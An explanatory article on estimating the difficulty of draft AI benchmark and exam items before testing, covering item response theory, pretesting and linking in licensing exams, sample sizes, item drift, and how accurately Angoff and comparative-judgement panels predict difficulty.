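# Predicting How Hard New AI Benchmark Items Will Be Before Any Model Is Run

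## What item difficulty means, and why predict it before a run

An item is one scored question or task in an exam or AI benchmark. Item difficulty prediction means estimating how hard an item will be before anyone has answered it. Examination boards have long wanted these estimates because they need to know how hard questions are when they assemble new tests. Makers of AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI models, now want them too.

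A benchmark designer might have 200 draft programming tasks, room for 100 in the finished benchmark, and no results from any model. Tasks that every model solves or every model fails don't help tell models apart. The designer wants a set that covers the range between those extremes, and so needs some idea of which drafts are hard.

A poor choice of items can hide real progress until someone adds the missing ones. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place a benchmark's items on a line from easiest to hardest and find the widest stretch with no items. They prove that if a model improves only on tasks within a stretch no wider than that gap, the benchmark can miss the improvement entirely, no matter how many times it is run. They also compared 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulty. In ten of them, the items would have to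 move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range to be evenly spread.

### Why there may be no runs to learn from

The most direct way to measure the difficulty of draft items is to run some models on them and count the failures. For short questions with short answers, this is cheap and usually sensible. Running agents costs more. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, the tools, prompts and control program through which it acts, and it may take dozens of steps on a single task and call the model at each one. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) cites a cost of $350 to $500 for an average agent run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real Python projects. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) lists newer, higher prices from June 2026 of $715 to $935 for one pass by each of three frontier models, and up to $2,270 on a related benchmark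 with longer tasks.

At the June prices, one attempt at each of 200 similar tasks costs roughly $290 to $370 per model, but one attempt per model is little evidence of a task's difficulty. To get stable difficulties for question-and-answer benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models and up to 32 attempts per item. Doing the same for 200 agent tasks at frontier prices would cost well over $100,000, and the designer would have to repeat part of the work whenever a task changed. For agent benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used results from a public leaderboard that others had already paid for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts for that leaderboard, at a total cost of about $40,000. Some runs cost far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings, for a single run of one model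 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions.

Researchers have found ways to make runs cheaper. Shi and colleagues stop an agent as soon as they can predict the outcome from its behaviour, which saves 13% to 26% of its steps. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, runs new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking of agents. Both methods learn from earlier runs on the same benchmark, which a designer with only untested drafts doesn't have.

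The need for secrecy can also prevent designers from running models on new items. Designers hold items back because published ones end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The model answered it, then wrote out the next problems in the test in order. Under a strict matching rule, it reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval tasks with their reference solutions, and 34.6% of the main set of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions.

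A trial run exposes an unpublished item if the designer has to send it to another company's servers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, requires the companies whose models it tests to retain none of the data. It still calls the test set "semi-private" because some leakage is possible over time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch. Security rules may also forbid examination boards from sending unreleased medical licensing questions to a commercial service, as Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) point out in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. They did their main work with open-weight models on a university's own platform. A benchmark designer can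 also run open-weight models privately, but then learns only how those models perform.

The last obstacle, which no budget can remove, is that the models that matter most to a new benchmark may not exist yet. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in early 2026, the best of four frontier models scored 0.50% on its semi-private set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same set. A trial run with the earlier models would have produced scores near zero on nearly all the games, giving little indication of which games would be hardest for later models.

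### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

An item's pass rate is the share of attempts at it that succeed, for a stated set of test-takers under stated conditions. Its failure rate is the share that fail. Psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, call the pass rate the item's facility or its p-value, which is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test. Scheuneman and Steinhaus (1987), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Item Difficulty and Discrimination*, a report for the testing organisation ETS, note that difficulty has traditionally been a statistical concept of this kind, which describes how examinees perform but not what about the item makes them perform that way.

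An item's pass rate depends on both its difficulty and the ability of the people or models that attempted it. A task that 30% of weak models solve is easier than one that 30% of strong models solve. Sun and colleagues reject the average failure rate as a measure of difficulty because it ignores how capable the failing models were.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that pull the two apart. Each test-taker gets a number for ability, θ, where ability means whatever knowledge, skill or other characteristic the test measures, as ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* has it. Each item gets a number for difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the distance between them:

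P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When a model's ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty (b), the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0 and a 27% chance on an item with b = 2. In human testing, ETS explains, a probability of .70 means that 70% of similar test-takers would answer correctly. For an AI model, it can also mean the share of repeated attempts that the model gets right, since a researcher can give it the same item a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts.

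The advantage of b over a raw pass rate is that it stays the same when the test-takers change. If three models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 attempt an item with b = 1, their expected pass rate is 50%. For models with abilities 2, 3 and 4, it is 85%. To find b, though, researchers normally fit abilities and difficulties together to a table showing which test-takers passed which items, and the designer with 200 drafts doesn't have that table.

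Items also differ in how sharply they separate the able from the less able. The two-parameter model adds a number for this, the discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a weak model with θ = 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a strong model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance. On an item with the same b but a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a single result is much weaker evidence of which model is better. Low discrimination often indicates a defect in the item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and found that many of the items with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct.

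When items vary in discrimination, there may be no single order of difficulty to predict. In the same example, the item with high discrimination is harder than the other for the weak model (12% against 38%) but easier for the strong model (88% against 62%). This reversal cannot happen under the Rasch model, where the order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker.

An item's difficulty depends on the test-takers and the conditions they work under, so a forecast that "models will fail this task" is incomplete unless it names the models and the set-up. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which describes a tool for building tests about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, measures an item's difficulty by how many of 12 models miss it. It calls this count "a panel-dependent calibration signal" and warns that ambiguous wording or a disputed answer could also raise it. Conditions can matter as much as the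 choice of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a minimal set-up where it carried forward only its own written notes. When ARC Prize let it keep its internal reasoning from one request to the next, the best score on the same games was 99.9%.

### Rates, order and separation

A designer might want to predict any of three things. The first is the absolute failure rate, such as whether today's best agent will fail a task 20% or 80% of the time. The second is the order of the items from easiest to hardest. The third is discrimination, or which items strong models pass and weak ones fail. A forecast can get one of these right and another wrong. A forecaster who puts every failure rate 30 points too low can still have the order right, and a task with a faulty answer key may rank as the hardest without separating strong models from weak ones.

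This section is mainly about the order of tasks by difficulty, which is easier to predict than their exact success rates. The order is enough for much of the designer's job. For example, a designer who trusts it can take every second task from the list and keep a spread of difficulty. But the order alone can't show that all 200 drafts are too easy. Ndzomga found a similar difference in forecasts about agents. Across several kinds of change in the agents under test, predictions of their ranking from a subset of tasks held up well (best correlations of 0.90 to 0.96), while predictions of their scores got much worse. This is encouraging only by analogy, because Ndzomga's forecasts ranked agents on tasks with known results, and the designer needs to rank tasks that no model has attempted.

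The usual measure of agreement between two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). It runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical one. To compute it when there are no ties, take the difference d between each item's true rank and its predicted rank, square the differences, add them up, and put the sum into this formula, where n is the number of items:

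ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are five items and the guesses of two imaginary judges, with rank 1 for the easiest:

| Item | Failure rate | True rank | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Judge X has swapped two pairs of neighbours, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Judge Y ranks the hardest item as the easiest but puts the other four in the right order. That one mistake raises the sum to 20 and lowers ρ to 0, even though Judge Y orders six of the ten pairs correctly. Ndzomga therefore also reports Kendall's tau, which counts correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs and is less affected by a large misplacement.

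As a rough guide, in a long list of items whose difficulties follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.5 means the judge orders about two in three pairs correctly, and 0.8 means about four in five. Random guessing orders half of them correctly. The same judge will get a lower ρ on items of nearly equal difficulty than on items that range from trivial to impossible.

### Where an estimate can come from

Test developers can estimate how difficult items are by trying them out, asking someone to judge them, or computing a prediction from their content.

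Trying items out is called pretesting. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes how developers in large human testing programmes put new, unscored questions into live tests and then analyse the answers. Xiong and colleagues note that pretesting takes time and money, needs enough examinees, and shows people questions that are supposed to stay secret.

Experts can estimate an item's difficulty without testing it on anyone. In the Angoff method, which examination boards use to set pass marks, they estimate what share of barely competent candidates would get each item right. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) calls expert calibration inconsistent and subjective compared with pretesting, which it says is more reliable but slow. Benchmark designers may also misjudge difficulty. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and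 AI" than the public ones, by design, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. The policy compares whole sets and does not explain the reversal, but the people who built the games were presumably as well placed as anyone to judge them.

For a computed prediction, researchers measure features of the item, such as the length of its text or the size of the correct solution, and use past results to learn which features go with failure. Language models can take part in all three methods. A language model can be an LLM rater, which judges how hard an item is without having to solve it, or a simulated examinee, which answers the item in place of a human so that researchers can estimate difficulty from its answers. It can also extract the features for a trained predictor, as in the work of Ge and colleagues. They score their forecasts by AUC,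 the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. They distinguish designers who already have results for some of their tasks from designers who have none. For the second group, which includes the designer with 200 untried drafts, they call the prediction "a coarse first estimate".

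## How pretesting measures difficulty

Researchers judge other ways of estimating difficulty by how close their estimates come to those from pretesting. Some exams cannot run without pretesting. The NCLEX, which nurses in the United States must pass to get a licence, is adaptive. After each answer, a computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and chooses an item that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. This requires a difficulty estimate for every item in advance. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the exam, gets these estimates by giving each new item, unscored, to a large sample of real candidates, according to its *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026).

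### From draft to scored item

Nursing instructors write the NCLEX items, and practising nurses check that each one is accurate and reflects current practice. The items then go into live exams unscored. According to Gorham and Reynolds (2005), in *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years*, each candidate for a registered nurse's licence answered 15 of them along with the scored items. The computer chose the unscored items at random instead of matching them to the candidate's ability, so both weak and strong candidates attempted each one.

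College Board puts eight unscored items into each student's SAT, a US college admission test, and makes them look like the scored ones. Its *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) explains that students who can't tell which items count will put full effort into all of them. College Board also places the unscored items at random, because an item's position can affect its results. Licensing exams keep new items away from the beginning and end of the test, where candidates are warming up or tired, according to Seo's *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* (2017).

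Once enough answers are in, the exam's statisticians decide whose answers to use. For the NCLEX, they use only those of first-time candidates who trained in the United States. They then screen the items for flaws. They look at how many candidates chose each option, since a "wrong" option that strong candidates prefer may be the right one. They calculate the item-total correlation, which shows whether candidates who do well on the whole test tend to get the item right. They also check for differential item functioning, where candidates of equal ability from different groups, such as men and women, have different pass rates on the same item.

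In an example from Seo, an item passes if its item-total correlation is above 0.3, its discrimination is above 1.0, its difficulty is between −2 and 2, and it shows no such group difference. The exam board tries items that don't pass again or deletes them. The limits on difficulty suit a licensing exam, which has little use for items that almost everyone fails. A benchmark designer who wants to leave room for better models would keep some of these items.

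Pretesting also checks item writers' predictions. College Board builds each family of SAT items from a single template, changing details such as the numbers, and its specialists design the items in a family to be equally hard. It then tries a subset of each family on students. If any item's pass rate differs from the subset's average by more than 0.05, College Board keeps the whole family out of scored tests, though the specialists may revise the template and try again.

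### Linking new items to an existing scale

Unlike pass rates, IRT difficulties can apply to groups other than the one that took the pretest, but only if the new items are on the same scale as the old ones. That scale has no natural zero. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty (θ − b), so adding half a point to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. If a new group does badly on a set of new items, the answers alone can't show whether the group is weak or the items are hard.

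Exam boards deal with this by giving the new group anchor items, whose difficulties are already known, alongside the new items. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the existing scale. Statisticians calibrate the new group's answers separately, setting the group's average ability to zero, and the anchors' average difficulty comes out at −0.1. If the anchors haven't changed, the new group's average ability must be 0.5 on the existing scale. Adding 0.5 to each new item's difficulty puts it on that scale, so an item that came out at 1.2 has b = 1.7.

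With the two-parameter model, the scale may also need stretching. The mean/sigma method, one of several that Seo lists, uses the averages and standard deviations (SD) of the anchors' difficulties:

b(old scale) = A × b(new scale) + B

where A = SD(old) / SD(new) and B = mean(old) − A × mean(new).

In a live exam, the scored items already have known difficulties, so they can serve as the anchors. In a separate trial, the versions of the test need to share some items. *Example 1* describes a pilot test with two versions of 18 items each, six of which appear in both. Each person answers only 18 items, but all 30 are placed on one scale. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* cites advice that the shared items should resemble the rest in content and difficulty. If one group happened to have studied the topic of the anchors, it would seem more able than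 it is, and the new items it attempted would seem harder than they are.

### How many test-takers a pretest needs

If an item's true pass rate is p and n independent test-takers attempt it, the typical error in the observed pass rate is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an item's true pass rate p is 0.6, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.024 with 400 test-takers and 0.155 with ten. The observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so a sample of 400 measures the pass rate to within about 5 percentage points, and a sample of ten to within about 30.

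Suppose two items have true pass rates of 60% and 50%, and a separate group attempts each. With groups of 400, the observed pass rates will be in the right order more than 99% of the time. With groups of ten, they will be in the right order 59% of the time, tied 16% and reversed 25%.

The formula can mislead when nobody passes. If all ten test-takers fail, the observed pass rate is zero, and substituting it for p gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But even on an item with a true pass rate of 26%, all ten would fail about one time in 20.

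The sample size needed for IRT calibration depends on the model. For the Rasch model, *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives the standard error of an item's difficulty as between 2/√n and 3/√n logits, where n is the number of test takers and a logit is one unit on the scale of θ and b. Linacre recommends 30 people to get within one logit with 95% confidence, 100 to get within half a logit, and 250 for high-stakes uses. As a rule of thumb, he also recommends at least eight right and eight wrong answers to each item. The NCLEX uses the Rasch model with about 400 to 500 candidates per item, which by Linacre's formula gives a standard error of 0.15 logits or less.

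Models with more parameters need more people. For multiple-choice items, College Board uses the three-parameter model, which adds a chance c that someone without the knowledge will answer correctly anyway:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Xi and Mazzeo (2023), in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates*, give 1,000 examinees per item as a common guideline for this model. They report that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what US schoolchildren know, typically requires at least 2,000 for its national tests. NCES, the federal statistics centre that runs the survey, says it tries each block of new items on about 2,000 students. But in simulations of one kind of adaptive test, *How big is big enough?* found 300 respondents per item adequate for estimating ability and deciding who passes.

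Schroeders and Gnambs (2025), in *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, recommend choosing a sample size by simulating the particular test instead of relying on a general rule. The researcher invents items with known properties, generates artificial answers to them, and checks how large the sample must be for calibration to recover those properties accurately.

### How well a few attempts recover the order

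Exam boards need accurate difficulty estimates because they use them to score people. A benchmark designer who only wants to rank items by difficulty needs far fewer attempts.

Let pᵢ be the true pass rate of item i. After n independent attempts, the observed pass rate is xᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error due to chance. Let V be the variance of the true pass rates across the items. The chance errors average out to zero for every item, whatever its pass rate, so the covariance between observed and true pass rates is V. For a single item, the variance of the error is the square of the standard error, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. If E is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across the items, the variance of the observed pass rates is V + E/n. The correlation between observed and true pass rates is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

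r = V / √(V × (V + E/n)) = √(nV / (nV + E))

Suppose the true pass rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. Then V = 0.3² = 0.09. E is the mean times one minus the mean, less the variance: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.16. The formula gives these correlations:

| Attempts per item | r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
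| 20 | 0.96 |

This is Pearson's correlation, which compares the pass rates rather than their ranks, but it is usually close to Spearman's ρ when pass rates vary this widely. By this measure, an expert's forecasts that correlate at 0.60 with the true pass rates are about as informative as a single attempt at each item.

A few attempts per item measure difficulty well here because the items differ so much. If the mean were the same but the standard deviation were only 0.1, one attempt per item would give r = 0.20, and reaching 0.86 would take 68 attempts per item.

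The formula assumes that attempts are random draws from the target population. Five students from the same class share a teacher and may all have missed the same topic, so their answers are weaker evidence than those of five students chosen at random. Likewise, five attempts by one AI model mostly show what that model can do.

### What has to stay the same

A pretest is only useful if its results hold for later test-takers, as they do for the NCLEX. Gorham and Reynolds compared the pretest difficulties of 5,234 items with the difficulties they calculated when the items first counted towards scores, and found a correlation of 0.957. Sampling error in the pretest alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.99, given samples of 400 or more and difficulties as varied as these. The rest of the gap from a perfect correlation must come from errors in the later estimates or from differences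 between the two occasions.

Such close agreement depends on conditions that exam boards work to maintain:

- The population is stable. Next year's first-time nursing candidates will have had much the same training as this year's.
- Everyone takes the test under standard conditions. College Board leaves students out of its norm groups if they had an accommodation it hasn't approved, because that might change what the test measures.
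- Test-takers are motivated, which is why exam boards disguise the unscored items.
- The answers come from separate people working independently, so each person adds new evidence.
- Nobody has seen the items before. The NCLEX computer never gives repeat candidates an item from their earlier exams.

AI models put most of these conditions in doubt, but even in human testing they don't hold forever.

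### Item parameter drift

In psychometrics, item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination. The Rasch model assumes that difficulties don't change systematically from one occasion to the next, but in practice they do, according to NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021), a report on a set of US school tests. Students may tell others about the items, heavy reuse may make them too familiar, or the skill the test measures may change. A leaked item gets easier, while an item on a topic that nursing schools no longer emphasise gets harder. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, call drift from such causes a serious threat to a test's validity and fairness.

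Gorham and Reynolds looked for drift in 6,691 NCLEX items used between 1994 and 2003. They counted an item as changed if its difficulty had moved by at least two standard errors, using the standard error of the first estimate from its use as a scored item. By this criterion, 58.9% had not changed, 21.7% had become easier and 19.4% had become harder. The changed items had moved by about 0.3 logits on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 57% or 43%.

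Some of this is probably noise, because the criterion ignores the error in the final estimate. If the first and final estimates were equally precise, about 16% of items would appear to have changed by chance alone. Gorham and Reynolds also suggest that biased ability estimates near the pass mark could explain part of the pattern.

The effect of exposure was less simple than expected. Candidates had answered the items whose difficulty changed about 25,000 times each on average, compared with about 12,000 times for the unchanged ones. But more than 110 items had no noticeable change in difficulty after over 50,000 uses each.

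Across all the items, the average change in difficulty was almost exactly zero. This is weak evidence that the exam as a whole stayed equally hard, because the researchers recalibrated the items using candidates' abilities, which the live exam had calculated from the items' existing difficulties. If every item had become easier by the same amount, the candidates would have seemed more able and the measured difficulties would have stayed the same. This kind of calibration can show that one item has drifted relative to the others, but it can't distinguish a leak of the whole exam from a better-prepared generation of candidates.

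Exam boards keep checking items already in use. If an item's difficulty changes moderately in the same direction in two successive testing periods, they replace the old value with the average of the two new ones, according to Seo. If it changes a lot, they remove the item at once. When Gorham and Reynolds wrote, the NCLEX was permanently dropping 200 to 300 items a year because candidates' results no longer fitted the recorded difficulties. The remaining items look stable partly because the exam had dropped many of the unstable ones.

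## How well experts judge difficulty: the Angoff method and its record

If experts could judge difficulty accurately by reading the questions, exam boards could save the cost of pretesting and keep their items secret. Many boards already collect such judgements to set pass marks, usually with the Angoff method, and researchers have spent decades comparing these estimates with candidates' results. Experts tend to put items in roughly the right order, but in most studies their estimates are not nearly accurate enough to replace a pretest.

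### How an Angoff panel works

In 1971, the psychometrician William Angoff suggested that judges decide whether a minimally competent person would answer each item correctly. According to Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, the version most people now call the Angoff method comes from a footnote, where Angoff suggested that judges instead estimate the proportion of such people who would answer correctly.

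The judges are usually teachers or practitioners who know both the subject and the candidates. Each judge imagines 100 candidates who would only just deserve to pass and estimates how many of them would get each item right. Suppose a judge's figures for a five-item test are 90, 80, 60, 40 and 30. Converted to probabilities, they add up to 3.0, so this judge expects a borderline candidate to score 3 out of 5. The average of all the judges' totals becomes the pass mark.

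*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical panel, held at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. Ten lecturers trained for two hours, practised on five questions and looked at the students' past grades. They then rated 120 multiple-choice questions, working alone and with the correct answers in front of them. The panel's pass mark was 69%, but individual judges' pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%.

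To narrow such gaps, many panels add a second or third round, in which judges discuss their estimates and revise them. Organisers may also show them how real candidates did on each item, which can improve the estimates a good deal. At two meetings that the British exam board OCR held for a qualification in teaching fitness, seven judges revised their estimates for two tests. For one test they only discussed the items, and the correlation between their estimates and the pass rates of borderline candidates fell from 0.23 to 0.19. For the other they also saw real pass rates, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Estimates revised after seeing real results are no longer forecasts, so a study of prediction has to use the ones judges made beforehand.

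Setting a pass mark is also easier than predicting the difficulty of each item. A judge who rates one item 20 points too high and another 20 points too low still gets the right total. A panel that gave every item 60% could set a good pass mark without showing which items are hard. Angoff estimates also describe borderline candidates, whereas an item's pass rate normally describes everyone who took the test. The estimates can still be used to predict difficulty, though the method wasn't designed for that.

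### Asking which of two items is harder

Some researchers ask for pairwise judgements instead. A judge looks at two items and says which is harder, without having to imagine 100 borderline candidates or put a number on anything. To turn many such answers into one scale, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a judged difficulty d. The chance that a judge will call item i harder than item j depends only on the distance between them:

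P(i judged harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(dᵢ − dⱼ)))

This is the Rasch model with a second item in place of the test-taker. If judges call item A harder than item B in 73% of comparisons, the model puts A one unit above B. If they call B harder than item C equally often, A is two units above C, and the model predicts that judges would call A harder than C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Judges therefore need to compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs (19,900 for 200 draft items), as long as the comparisons connect all the items.

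Distances on this scale measure how consistently judges pick the same item as harder, not how often candidates fail. If every judge notices that one item is slightly harder than another, the model will place the two far apart, even if their pass rates differ by only 2 percentage points. To convert judged difficulties into pass rates, researchers need some items for which they have both.

### Measured against real candidates

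*Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (Bejar, 1983), an ETS study, was the most direct test of whether experts could replace pretesting. Its items came from the Test of Standard Written English, a multiple-choice test that college applicants took alongside the SAT. Students looked for errors in sentences or chose the best correction. The experts were four ETS test developers with between 3 and 20 years of experience with tests of this kind.

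Bejar began with three training sessions of three hours each. The developers rated an item, explained their ratings to each other, rated it again and then saw the real figures, which came from nearly 2,000 students. Their combined ratings correlated below 0.50 with the real difficulties, and their agreement before discussion didn't improve from one session to the next. Bejar then added four sessions, each on particular kinds of error, such as faulty verb tenses or dangling modifiers. In a final session, the developers rated 100 new items using a table of the average difficulty of each kind of error.

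Bejar had decided that ratings could replace pretesting if they correlated with the real difficulties at about 0.80, because that was roughly how well the difficulties of the same items agreed when students took them on two occasions. This standard is fairly lenient, given that the equivalent figure for the NCLEX nursing exam is 0.957, but the developers' ratings fell far short of it. The ratings did reflect some expertise, since across both types of item together, each developer did better than a simple rule that gave every item the average difficulty for its kind of error. But on sentence-correction items alone, the rule did slightly better than the panel, and the developers could not explain why two items with the same kind of error differed in difficulty.

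Even teachers who know the students well may not predict item difficulty accurately. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers' accuracy was not high for the students as a whole, and it was worse for borderline students, the group whose performance judges estimate in the Angoff method. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and students' results on multiple-choice questions in Portuguese.

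Tom Benton, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, worked out in 2020 how many real candidates it would take to match the experts. He used six mathematics papers for the GCSE, an exam that most English students take at 16. Each paper had 22 to 39 items and more than 5,000 candidates. Experts had already compared the items' difficulty in pairs for a study by the exams regulator, and Benton correlated the resulting difficulty estimates with candidates' average marks on each item. The correlations were negative, because harder items earn fewer marks, and ranged in size from 0.26 to 0.57.

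He then picked one candidate at random, used that candidate's marks to estimate each item's difficulty, and repeated this 100 times for each paper. On most of the papers, the experts' judgements were about as informative as the answers of a single candidate, and a sample of five candidates was almost certain to be more informative than the experts. Even one candidate's answers carry some information about difficulty, since the small-sample formula for pretests gives a correlation of about 0.44 for one attempt per item when items vary as much as these did.

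Benton also checked whether the experts' errors would cancel out over a whole test. He split the longest paper at random into two halves worth 50 marks each and used the judgements to predict which half was harder. In 100 such splits, the prediction was wrong 28 times.

A companion study, *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020), seems at first more favorable to the experts. Bramley used the answers of 15,731 real examinees to build two 60-mark tests, then tried to find the pass mark on one that matched a known pass mark on the other. He simulated the panels' judgments by adding random errors to the true item difficulties until the judgments and true difficulties correlated at 0.6, a level he considered representative of published Angoff studies. He also tried an optimistic 0.9. For comparison, he estimated the pass mark from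 the real answers of 90 examinees per test.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error, low pass mark | Typical error, high pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel, correlation 0.6 | 2.3 marks | 2.1 marks |
| Simulated panel, correlation 0.9 | 1.3 marks | 1.1 marks |
| 90 examinees per test, from three schools | 2.5 marks | 2.2 marks |
| 90 examinees per test, chosen at random | 1.8 marks | 1.5 marks |

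In Bramley's simulation, a realistic panel did about as well as 90 examinees from three schools, while Benton found that such a panel is worth about one candidate. These results seem to conflict mainly because the two studies set different tasks. In the simulation, different groups took the two tests, so the examinees' results, unlike the judges', also contained errors from estimating which group was more able. Bramley also assumed that the judges knew the average difficulty of the items and how widely difficulty varied, and were wrong only about individual items. Real judges make other mistakes too. In a study of real panels that Bramley cites, the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.49. A designer who wants to rank items faces the task Benton studied, where errors on individual items don't cancel out.

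### Where experts have done better

Some panels have come much closer to Bejar's standard. *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that ETS test writers were "quite good" at predicting the difficulty of analogy items, which ask for two words related in the same way as another pair. Part of their difficulty comes from rare vocabulary and obscure relationships, which an expert can see by reading the item. The writers also picked up on something more, because a statistical model that used such features did not fully account for their judgements.

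Experts may also do better if they have something to compare each item with. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave Angoff judges a rating scale marked with example items whose pass rates were already known. The judges' average ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 with the real difficulties.

These anchor items seem to help only judges who know the test-takers. Quek (1989), in *An Alternative Way of Estimating Test Item Statistics for Test Development*, reviews two experiments from the early 1950s by Lorge and Kruglov. Doctoral students with no special experience of teaching arithmetic estimated the difficulty of arithmetic items, and knowing the difficulty of 30 of the items made no significant difference to their estimates for the rest. Experienced mathematics teachers given the same kind of information did get closer to the real pass rates. Judges also seem to need subject knowledge. In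 another study Quek reviews, eight people without medical training rated 30 items from a medical exam, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with how hard medical students found the items.

Quek's own experiment produced one of the most favourable results for experts. Malaysia was writing at least 3,800 draft items a year for its national exams and trying them out on about 20,000 students, so the exam authorities had reason to want a cheaper method. Quek recruited 30 experienced chemistry teachers, gave half of them two days of training, and asked all of them to estimate pass rates for two 40-item papers using ten anchor items. Training made the estimates more accurate. Quek found no significant difference in accuracy between the teachers who had proved competent at the task and a trial run on students.

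That doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, because a study with 80 items could easily miss a moderate difference. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible. The teachers taught the same syllabus every year to students preparing for the same exam, and they had anchor items from earlier candidates. A designer whose drafts nobody has attempted would have to borrow anchors from another test and hope they were similar enough.

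### Why correlations depend on the spread of items

The same judge will get a higher correlation on items that vary more in difficulty, so part of the variation between studies comes from differences in the items rather than in the judges.

To separate the judges' skill from the spread of the items, researchers can look at the typical error that remains when they predict pass rates from the judgements. If S is the standard deviation of the items' pass rates and r is the correlation, this error is approximately:

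typical error = S × √(1 − r²)

Suppose the typical error is 20 percentage points in two studies. If the standard deviation of the pass rates is 22 points in the first study and 30 in the second, the correlations will be 0.42 and 0.75. A reader who saw only the correlations would think the second group of judges was far better.

A wide spread in item difficulty may explain one of the most encouraging results for comparative judgement. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, argue that earlier studies were disappointing because judges had rated each item separately. They asked judges to rank SAT mathematics items by difficulty, seven at a time, and found them reasonably successful, with little difference between judges from different backgrounds. The typical correlation for a set of seven was 0.79, but the pass rates had a large standard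 deviation of about 28 points, and Benton calculated a typical error of 19 points. In an older study, experts ranked the items of a British exam on road haulage and passenger transport and achieved a correlation of only 0.18. The pass rates there had a standard deviation of 17 points, and the typical error was also 17 points, slightly smaller than in the SAT study despite the much lower correlation.

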